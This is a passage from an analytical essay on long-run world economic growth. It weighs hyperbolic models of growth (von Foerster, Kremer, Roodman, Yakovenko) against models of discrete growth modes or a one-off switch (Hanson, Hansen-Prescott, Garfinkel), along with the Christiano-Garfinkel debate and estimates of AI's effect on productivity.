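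The other recent data are mixed. In the UK, Batten finds that computer programming and consultancy added 0.10 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 2023 to 2025, up from 0.01 in the 2010s. Computers followed a similar path in the United States, where the industries that made them gained first and those that used them gained later. UK industries that adopted AI more tended to improve more, but adoption explains only a tenth of the variation, and Batten calls the result a correlation. *AI productivity growth won't match the computer revolution* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. By that measure, US productivity was growing by just 0.2% a year in late 2025.

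For the longer run, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add up to 1 point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Other published forecasts for the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 points. If US output per person would otherwise keep growing at 2%, an extra point would cut its doubling time from 35 years to 23. An extra point would also be more than Crafts found for steam at its peak, and about as much as electricity added in the 1920s. Bontadini and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that AI transforms how science is done, so their estimate is not an upper limit.

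## Does world output fit a hyperbola, and why would it?

If growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, no particular invention is needed to explain the Industrial Revolution. World population and output follow a hyperbola fairly closely over long periods, possibly because more people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. But the fit is poor around the Industrial Revolution, because output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier trend implied. Since about 1980, output has grown more slowly than the curve predicts.

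### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because the animals compete for food, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger human population might feed and protect itself better and therefore grow faster.

To test this, the three engineers collected 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The curve that fitted best was

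N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where N is the number of people. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and the estimates typically lay within about 7% of it. The years run out at 2026.87, with a margin of error of 5.5 years. That decimal does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out.

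On this curve, population always doubles in about half the time remaining. Von Foerster and colleagues also checked how early someone could have found the date. Using only population estimates for the centuries before their own time, they calculated, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. (None of the three had such estimates, of course.)

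The curve held up for a while after 1960. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was even above the curve. This was partly luck, because population had risen about 12% above the curve by 1970 and its growth then slowed. By 1994 the curve was catching up, since it required growth of 3% a year and actual growth was about half that. For 2019 the formula gives more than 20 billion people, roughly three times the real number.

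The curve also fails when extended into the past. Von Foerster and colleagues traced it back to a population of one and got a date 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The curve fit about two thousand years of population estimates well, but they had only a loose argument about cooperation to explain why.

### From more people to faster growth

In 1993, Kremer proposed an economic explanation for hyperbolic growth. His model combines the Malthusian economy, in which better technology leads to more people, with the idea that more people lead to better technology.

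Start with output Y, which depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. If land has weight α, and we measure land so that its quantity is 1, then

Y = A · P^(1−α)

Dividing by P gives income per person:

y = A · P^(−α)

In a Malthusian economy, population growth pulls income back to subsistence. Kremer assumes that this happens at once, so income is always at the subsistence level, ȳ. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for population gives

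P = (A / ȳ)^(1/α)

Population therefore depends only on technology. If α is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate of land's share, doubling A eventually raises the population eightfold. In growth rates, this becomes

growth of P = (1/α) · growth of A

Next come the ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. A useful invention improves production by a certain percentage wherever people adopt it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many improvements, and with r for research productivity per person,

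growth of A = r · P

Combining the last two equations gives

growth of P = (r/α) · P

So the population growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, which is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect of 1. Output grows at the same rate because income per person stays constant.

The crucial assumption is that technology is nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better crop rotation doesn't stop another from using it. Any number of people can use the same idea, whereas a field has to feed more people when the population grows. Without this property, doubling the population would double both the number of ideas and the number of people who needed them, and growth would not speed up.

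Kremer's argument is consistent with large countries often being poor, because inventions spread across borders and a country's technology depends on the number of people whose ideas it can use. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) but uses inventions from all over the world. Poor people may also have less opportunity to invent, so a baby boom that lowered incomes could reduce the total number of inventions. With land's share at a third, however, this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. The problem doesn't arise in the model over the long run, because population grows only when better technology can support more people at the same income.

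A more serious worry is that ideas may get harder to find. Charles Jones suggested a more general equation for technology:

dA/dt = r · P · A^φ

Here φ determines how existing technology affects further progress. In the simple model φ is 1, and a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0, they add the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage keeps shrinking as technology improves. Working through the same steps gives a scale effect of

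B = 1 − α · (1 − φ)

With α at a third and φ at 0, B is two-thirds. Growth still accelerates, because the number of inventors rises quickly enough to make up for the harder search. If α stays at a third, growth would stop accelerating only if φ fell to −2, where each doubling of technology makes the next absolute gain four times as hard. So hyperbolic growth doesn't require the convenient assumption that φ is 1, although the steepness of the curve depends on φ.

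Technology that bred more technology, regardless of the number of people, could produce the same population history, but only if φ were about 4. Technology growth would then rise eightfold whenever the level of technology doubled. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth.

The link between income and population is the weaker part of the model. In a fuller version, Kremer drops the assumption that population adjusts at once, and technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply. Incomes then rise, and once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth slows. Hyperbolic growth therefore ends in this version instead of running to infinity.

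### What Kremer's regressions show

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990 by comparing the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate during the period. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and starting population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. A line through zero fitted the data well, as the model predicts.

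The next table compares that line with the growth rates in Kremer's own data.

| Start of period | Population | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) | Growth in his data (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Year 1 | 170 million | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85 | 0.83 |
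| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The line fits reasonably well from 1500 until the middle of the twentieth century. In the early periods it is wrong by a factor of five or ten. Those errors are tiny in percentage points, so they barely affect the 92%, but they greatly change the implied history. If the population had grown along this line from 4 million in 10,000 BCE, it would have reached only about 5 million by 1500, instead of more than 400 million. Either the scale effect is smaller than 1, so that small populations grow faster than the line predicts, or something besides population made ancient growth faster. The ancient figures are mostly guesses, but no plausible correction to them would close a gap that large.

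Kremer also estimated the scale effect instead of fixing it at 1. His estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960, when population growth began to level off.

In all these estimates, growth was faster when there were more people. This would also be true if growth had been slow and steady until a single jump around 1800, because every period after the jump would have both a larger population and faster growth. Kremer therefore tested for a break in the relationship in 1800. He found none using all his data, but could find one using only the data up to 1960. He thought it plausible that people became better at inventing around 1800, or that a group of related inventions happened to arrive together.

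He also repeated the test at successive dates, using only the data up to each one. When he gave every period equal weight, the relationship was statistically significant by 4000 BCE and remained so until the second century, when the Roman Empire began to decline. It became significant again around 1000, lost significance with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and regained it by 1500, well before industry could have affected world population. When he gave longer periods more weight, the relationship was significant throughout.

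The population figures are too unreliable for this to be good evidence of early acceleration. They come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, whereas in the United Nations' figures, population grew no faster in the fifteen centuries after the year 1 than in the ten thousand years before it. Kremer got similar results from three older sets of world estimates, but each of those also extends into the nineteenth or twentieth century and so includes the modern acceleration.

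### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other evidence compares regional population densities rather than growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice sheets raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If all of these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people. They should then have produced more inventions, and so supported more people per square kilometre by the time Columbus restored contact.

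Kremer calculated the population density his model implies for each region in 1500, setting research productivity so that the Old World figure matches the historical estimate.

| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
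| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | none | 0 | |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the four surviving regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

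Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) describes a possible reason for Tasmania's position. People with sophisticated tools settled the island 34,000 years ago, but by the eighteenth century their descendants hunted with rocks and crude clubs. Tasmania's population was then about 4,000. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model of how skills pass between generations to argue that the population had at some point become too small to maintain complex skills. Kremer notes that the islanders lost the ability to make bone tools, though they probably invented a simple boat about four thousand years ago.

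Tasmania is persuasive evidence that very small, isolated groups can lose technology, but Kremer's model also requires hundreds of millions of people to invent faster than tens of millions. The relevant comparison for that claim is between the Old World and the Americas, which the model fits poorly. It predicts an American population density about a sixth of Kremer's figure, which is itself at the low end of published estimates. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed research productivity more than six times as high as in his regressions. He suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and an underestimate of population in 10,000 BCE.

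The odds of 1 in 24 also hold only if nothing else about a large landmass helps technology. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did, and a large landmass is likely to have more of them whatever its population. With only five regions, we can't separate this advantage from the effect of having more inventors. I think the comparison modestly supports the idea that population matters, but it barely helps us estimate how strongly.

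### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman applies the same reasoning to output, which can pay for research and equipment as well as feed more people. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. A generation later, it has invested enough to have two units of each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each stock rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

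The standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, doesn't produce hyperbolic growth because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. In Roodman's version, output affects every input, and the economy almost always speeds up or decays. Acceleration is thus a natural result of a fairly ordinary growth model, while steady growth requires a special assumption. But expecting acceleration to continue also assumes that population and research will keep responding to output as they once did.

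Roodman's paper, which he wrote in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, then adds chance. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error with no later consequences. But a plague that halves output also leaves fewer people to invent things, so it delays growth for generations. Roodman's equation lets each shock carry forward:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) · dt + σ · Y^(1+B/2) · dW

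The first part is hyperbolic growth. The term with δ allows for knowledge and equipment that wear out or get lost. In the last term, dW is a tiny random step, up or down, and σ sets the size of these steps. Because Y appears in every term, bad luck today lowers expected growth tomorrow.

Roodman fitted this to 36 estimates of gross world product (GWP) between 10,000 BCE and 2019, using one figure per decade after 1950. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because older figures are even more conjectural and because innovations may have spread quite differently before people had language. He estimates the scale effect at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is far above zero and far below 1. At 0.55, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

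When Roodman fits his model to population alone, the scale effect is again only about half of Kremer's, so the lower estimate comes mainly from the statistical method. In Roodman's model, shocks to the growth rate are smaller when the economy is smaller, so his curve has to fit ancient growth rates more closely than Kremer's line does.

Roodman also runs the equation many times from the same starting point, with different random shocks each time. Among twenty simulated histories that start with the world's output in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by the year 5000. The median explosion comes in 1527. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs, which Roodman calls the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because he chose the parameters to make the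 actual history likely and the simulated histories vary so widely.

He also tested his model against constant exponential growth, which did much worse. But hardly anyone believes that output grew at one rate from the Stone Age to the present, and rejecting that idea doesn't help us choose between a hyperbola and a history with one or two jumps.

### The explosion in 2047

When the simulations start instead from output in 2019, half of them reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation continues to hold. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign of instability, meaning that output might rise enormously, perhaps because of AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then crashed to zero.

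The median date depends on which data Roodman uses. If he includes output back to one million BCE, it moves to 2041 with one figure per decade after 1950, or to 2060 with annual figures. If he uses only population data, it moves to 2175.

The predicted date also changes as new data arrive. With data only up to 2000, Roodman gets a median explosion date of 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moves it to 2047, so the date moved about ten months later for every year that passed. With De Long's series up to 2000, the median is 2022, which has passed without an explosion. A forecast whose date moves this quickly is a poor guide to timing, even if the long-run tendency behind it is real.

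### Was the Industrial Revolution on trend?

On a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and the years left until 2047, GWP follows a nearly straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples. But these scales make errors in the growth rate hard to see. Roodman's equation, with his estimates inserted and the shocks left out, gives the growth rate that the curve implies at any level of output. The next table compares these rates with growth in his data.

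| Period | Growth implied by the curve, from start to end of period (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.20 to 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1950 to 1980 | 1.7 to 3.5 | 4.4 |
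| 1980 to 2000 | 3.5 to 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 4.9 to 7.1 | 3.6 |

Growth was slower than the curve implies in every period before 1700, faster in every period from 1820 to 1980, and slower again after that. If output followed a hyperbola with random shocks, the errors should not fall into three long runs. To be on the curve in 2019, world output would have had to grow by about 7% a year, twice its actual rate.

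Since the curve is fitted to all the data, including the twentieth century, this comparison can't show what the earlier trend implied. To test that, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated many paths from there to 1820, and checked where the real figure fell among them. Output of $741 billion in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, so only one path in twenty had grown more. He then added the 1820 figure, refitted the model, and repeated the test for 1870, continuing in the same way for later dates.

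Output in 1870 was above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the fast growth up to 1820, and so was output in 1913. The percentiles since 1990 have all been low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and independent of one another. Roodman had 14 of them, so the chance of three in a row above the 90th would be about 1%.

The result for 1820 could partly reflect bad data. If output in 1700 was 25% higher than Roodman's estimate, growth between 1700 and 1820 would have been 0.33% a year instead of 0.52%, and the 1820 figure would probably be unremarkable. An error of 25% is within the margin of error for population in 1700. Bad data can't explain the results for 1870 and 1913, because the estimates for those years are much better.

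Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model can't fully account for a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution. That seems right, and the finding is more convincing because he was trying to fit history with a single curve. A simple hyperbola fitted to earlier data implies that growth would speed up in the nineteenth century, but by much less than it did.

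Income per person departs from a hyperbola even more clearly. When Roodman fits his model to world income per person, he estimates a scale effect of 1.7, and the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. The model can't reproduce thousands of years of nearly constant income followed by a rapid rise. Total output looks smoother because most of its growth before 1850 came from population growth, which had been speeding up since at least 1500.

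### A new curve around 1700

Yakovenko, a physicist, recently fitted world population again, using figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that one hyperbola could not cover the whole period. His equation has two parts:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first part alone would give exponential growth, and the second alone would give a hyperbola. The first part dominates while population is small. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially and doubled about every 1,900 years. The second part then became more important, so growth gradually sped up.

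After about 1700 the population rose far above this curve. To fit the next three centuries, Yakovenko needed new values for both T and C, and the resulting curve soon becomes a nearly pure hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. In 1693, when the two curves cross, the population grows 0.09% a year on the old curve and 0.39% on the new one. If the population had stayed on the old curve, it would be only about 0.8 billion today.

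The switch may have been less abrupt than this suggests. In Kremer's figures, population was already growing by 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700, twice the rate the old curve gives for 1700. Two separate curves will also fit better than one simply because they have twice as many parameters, and Yakovenko doesn't test whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters.

Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose together from 1700 to 2000. The timing is a problem, because in 1700 hardly anyone outside Britain relied on coal, and Britain had only about 1% of the world's people. New food crops, or recovery from the disasters of the seventeenth century, could explain faster growth at that date at least as well. Coal more plausibly explains why growth kept speeding up after 1800.

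In Yakovenko's results, growth was already accelerating before 1700, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. The results are consistent with a history in which a growing population slowly raised the growth rate for thousands of years, and then something raised it much faster. The evidence for the slow phase is weaker, though, because his population figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which draws on McEvedy and Jones's atlas.

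## Was the Industrial Revolution a jump between steady growth rates instead?

World growth sped up over more than three centuries, so it did not jump suddenly. It may still have moved from one fairly steady rate to another, because the figures before 1500 fit steady growth as well as they fit gradual acceleration. Robin Hanson goes further and describes all of history as a series of steady growth rates. His model fits the record better than a simple hyperbola, though it has more adjustable parameters. His forecast that the economy will next double every two weeks assumes an industrial growth rate the world has never reached.

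### Adding up growth modes

Hanson assumes that a faster way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own pace until it is most of the economy. In the simplest version, world output is a sum of exponentials:

output = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term is a growth mode with its own starting size c and doubling time T. Suppose farming doubles every 900 years and industry every 15. While industry is 1% of output, world output grows by 0.12% a year, compared with 0.08% for farming alone. Once industry reaches 10% of output, it takes only another 97 years to reach 90%, and over that time world output growth rises from 0.5% to 4.2% a year.

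In May 2000, Hanson fitted this sum to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE. He took them from De Long, but replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE with newer population estimates. A sum of four modes had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

One of the four modes doubles every 58 years, and Hanson couldn't say what it was. It seems to be there only because growth sped up more slowly than a plain sum of farming and industry allows. Without it, the fit was visibly much worse. He therefore tried a second version, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

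output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Its growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). When a is 1, the function is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow.

| | Plain sum | CES version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
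| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode doubles every | 58 years | |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Farming overtakes hunting in | 4700 BCE | 4856 BCE |
| Industry becomes the largest mode in | 1903 | 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

For the switch from hunting to farming, a is 2.4, which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. For the switch from farming to industry, it is only 0.094. Hanson suggests that farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farm tools.

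Because *a* is so low, industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, between roughly 1806 and 2234. Industry alone would double every 6.3 years, or grow by 11% a year, but the world economy is still growing far more slowly than that. Hanson therefore describes the move to industry as unfinished in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

The next table shows the doubling time that these fitted values imply for the middle of each period.

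| Period | CES version | De Long's figures, with new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 909 years | 1,070 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 860 | 680 |
| 1500 to 1700 | 310 | 260 |
| 1700 to 1800 | 96 | 123 |
| 1800 to 1850 | 50 | 48 |
| 1850 to 1900 | 33 | 31 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 23 | 26 |
| 1950 to 2000 | 16 | 15 |

This is a close match, but the CES version has no jump around the Industrial Revolution. Its growth speeds up continuously from about 1500, much as it would on a hyperbola. It differs from a hyperbola in that growth is nearly constant for thousands of years before then, and eventually levels off at 11% a year instead of rising without limit.

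The match has been worse since 2000. The CES version implies a doubling time of 13 years for 2010. Output actually grew by about 3.6% a year between 2000 and 2019, and adding 0.7 percentage points for new goods, as De Long did, gives a doubling time of 16 years.

### How much the good fit is worth

Both of Hanson's versions have eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. The hyperbola in his comparison also has no random shocks, so any deviation caused by a plague or war counts as error in its fit. Roodman's model, in which the effects of shocks carry forward, would be a fairer comparison.

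The evidence for Hanson's hunting mode is three rough population guesses: 10,000 in two million BCE, half a million in 750,000 BCE and about 4 million in 10,000 BCE. They imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years over the first interval and about 250,000 over the second. This is consistent with steady growth, but three such figures can't show that growth was steady. The geneticists who supplied the earliest figure concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth.

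Hanson also tested his method by using only data up to 1900 to forecast growth over the next century. The plain sum forecast a 35-fold increase, close to the 37-fold increase in De Long's figures. The CES version, which Hanson prefers, forecast only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the changeover to industry in 2060. The plain sum's success is less impressive because De Long's figures include a multiplier for new goods, which accounts for a factor of two in the actual increase and is assumed to grow at a constant rate.

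### From 6.3 years to two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed growth up by about as much as earlier modes did:

From hunting to farming: 224,000 / 909 = 246 times faster

From farming to industry: 909 / 6.3 = 144 times faster

He adds a third case by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so growth in the hunting era was roughly 150 times faster. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three factors in turn gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

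The narrow range is misleading, because it depends heavily on the figure of 6.3 years. If the next speedup matches the last one, the next doubling time is

6.3 / (909 / 6.3) = 6.3² / 909 = 0.044 years, or 2.3 weeks

The predicted doubling time of the next growth mode depends on the square of industry's doubling time, so tripling industry's makes the prediction nine times as long. De Long's figures for 1950 to 2000 give industry a doubling time of 15 years, which implies that the economy would double every three months in the next mode. Without his multiplier for new goods, industry's doubling time is 18 years, and the next mode's would be a little over four months.

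The plain sum fits almost as well but gives a much wider range of doubling times, from 0.05 to 4 years. This is close to Hanson's first forecast of one month to four years, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998). The forecast moved to two weeks mostly because of a different assumption about how modes combine, and hardly at all because of new evidence about growth.

Hanson kept both models in a later version of the paper, from the end of 2000, but was more cautious about the forecast. In May, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. In the later text, quoted in *a note on historical economic growth*, he changed this to "could see" and put the doubling time at "roughly two weeks or less". He says in the later version's abstract that the history "weakly suggests" a mode whose doubling time is measured in days. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives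 a slightly longer doubling time of a month or less.

The date is even less certain. If each mode ends after output has grown by about as much as it did under farming or hunting, the CES version puts the next changeover in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put it between 2067 and 2120.

Roodman objects that the model doesn't explain why a new mode appears. Taken literally, it implies that industry already existed two million years ago, at a tiny size, and has been doubling ever since. Hanson suggests instead that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy gets more chances to discover one. Either explanation would bring back the scale effect, with growth again depending on the economy's size but rising in steps.

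### Constant growth up to 1700

The one-off transition is a simpler claim because it doesn't require a regular pattern of growth modes. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel suggests that some barrier to growth fell around the Industrial Revolution, or some new feedback began. He thinks growth in each earlier era was more likely irregular than steady, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

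Any test of this has to leave out the Industrial Revolution, because a single jump in the growth rate would also make growth seem to rise with size. Garfinkel therefore estimated the scale effect, B, using only the standard population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The 95% range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, so the test rejects Kremer's value of 1 but can't reject constant growth, for which B is zero. When Garfinkel added the data one date at a time, B did not become clearly positive until about 1750.

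The range is wide, however. Population rose about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. With B at 0.5, the growth rate would have risen tenfold, and with B at −0.2 it would have fallen by 60%. Roodman's estimate of B for population, about half of Kremer's, is at the edge of the range. The test is therefore evidence against the steepest version of the hyperbola, but it provides little evidence for or against a milder one.

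The result also depends on how much weight each period gets. A single plague affects an average over thousands of years less than an average over a century, which is a reason to give long periods more weight. When Garfinkel did this, B was clearly positive for most of the end dates he tried. But this result came mostly from the period between 10,000 and 5,000 BCE, when population hardly grew. Without that period, B was again not clearly positive until the end date reached roughly the Industrial Revolution. A single speedup when farming began could produce the same pattern.

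Garfinkel gives these regressions little weight himself, because so many of the population figures are guesses.

### How an economy could switch only once

Economists have built many models in which an economy moves from slow growth to fast without any earlier acceleration. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, assume that people know two ways of making the same good. Farms use land, capital and labour, while factories need only capital and labour:

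farm output = A_M · K^φ · N^μ · L^(1−φ−μ)

factory output = A_S · K^θ · N^(1−θ)

K is capital, N is labour and L is a fixed amount of land. A_M and A_S are the productivity of farms and factories, and each grows at its own constant rate. Unlike in Kremer's model, these rates don't depend on population size.

At first, factories are too unproductive to cover their costs, so everyone farms. This farming economy is Malthusian, so steady improvements in farming make population and output grow at a constant rate while wages stay flat.

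A factory becomes profitable when

A_S > (r/θ)^θ · (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. The right-hand side is what labour and capital cost per unit of factory output when A_S is 1. In the farming economy, w and r are constant, so this side doesn't change. The left-hand side keeps growing, so it must eventually overtake the right. If factory productivity starts at a tenth of the level required and improves by 1% a year, the first factories open after 230 years.

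Workers and capital then move into factories, where a shortage of land can't limit growth. In the long run, income per person grows at the rate of factory productivity growth divided by labour's share of income, 1 − θ. If factory productivity grows by 1.2% a year and labour's share is 60%, income per person grows by a steady 2% a year. The switch happens once, and nothing in the model would cause another.

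Hansen and Prescott cite the falling importance of land as evidence. The value of US farmland fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990. This fits their model, but it would also fit almost any account in which industry replaces farming.

Hansen and Prescott's model assumes much of what it needs to explain. In the model, factory methods improve at a steady rate for centuries before anyone uses them, but most people learn to improve a machine by using it. The model also leaves out institutions that might stop people from adopting new methods. It shows that a single switch can happen without any change in how technology advances, but not that history worked this way.

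### Do jumps fit only because they have more parameters?

In comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano says he thinks that a history with jumps has an unfair advantage. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than Roodman's hyperbola, so they should fit better even if growth accelerated gradually. Christiano generated random histories from models in which growth accelerates smoothly, and found that two unrelated curves joined together often fitted them well, although the histories contained no real break.

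Garfinkel replied that he has reasons besides the fit. He finds it hard to believe that one equation with a few fixed numbers could describe such different economies. Foragers couldn't store up much capital, while farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals and did almost no organised research. Most economic historians also see the Industrial Revolution as a break.

Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. If institutions, energy, education and research each changed at a different time, growth would have sped up gradually. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, and that some caused others. In the historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. This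 chain of causes is plausible, but it would produce an acceleration spread over generations.

Roodman wanted both sides to state how large and how persistent they expect random shocks to be. Otherwise, anyone can draw any curve and call the remaining errors noise. With those assumptions stated, researchers could calculate how probable the actual record is under each model and penalise the model with more parameters. Christiano expects the hyperbolic model to score higher, but neither he nor Garfinkel ran the comparison. It would be worth running for the centuries after 1500, but for earlier periods it would mostly test McEvedy and Jones's guesses.

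### Running growth backwards

Christiano's most concrete argument takes the growth of the last two thousand years and runs it backwards. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

With 170 million people in the year 1, that would leave only about 13,000 people worldwide in 10,000 BCE. Published estimates range from 1 million to 10 million, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period.

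But this calculation includes the years from 1500 to 1700, when everyone agrees that growth was faster. Stopping at 1500 makes a large difference. If we extend the population growth rate between the years 1 and 1500 back to 10,000 BCE, the figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas give about 380,000 people at that date, which is still too few. But Biraben's figures give 5 million, and the United Nations figures give 10 million.

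So the argument works only with a low estimate for the year 1. Christiano himself noted that if growth since then had been only twofold, this would imply a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which he found far more plausible. Better evidence about the populations of the Roman and Han empires could settle this, since a large share of the world's people lived there then.

### The centuries after 1500

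Growth clearly rose continuously after 1500, and Christiano says three plain exponentials fit this period terribly. Hanson had found the same problem, so his plain sum needed the unnamed mode. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend when output is plotted against doubling time on logarithmic scales. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude, and in Roodman's more careful test, nineteenth-century growth was well above the earlier trend.

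Garfinkel accepts that growth rose gradually but denies that this favours a hyperbola. A transition between steady growth rates can take several centuries, especially for the world as a whole, because countries industrialise at different times. He also thinks chance helped, since maize and potatoes brought from the Americas after Columbus let farmers in Europe and China feed more people on land too poor for wheat or rice.

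China is Garfinkel's best example of growth without industry. Its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, according to figures Christiano consulted, and Christiano first took this as a sign that China was not far behind Europe. Garfinkel replied that farmers were mostly bringing new land into use. By one set of estimates he cites, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and real income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the burst of population growth was probably temporary, but he still thought China might well have industrialised within another 500 or 1,000 years.

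This exchange weakens the case for using world population after 1500 as a measure of invention, but it doesn't refute the scale effect. Garfinkel asks why the breakthrough came in Britain when China had about thirty times as many people. Kremer's theory is about the number of people who share ideas, and it doesn't predict which country will industrialise first. Under the theory, local conditions could have decided where industrialisation began, while the number of people sharing ideas affected when. More accurate output figures would not settle this, because we have only one history to check it against.

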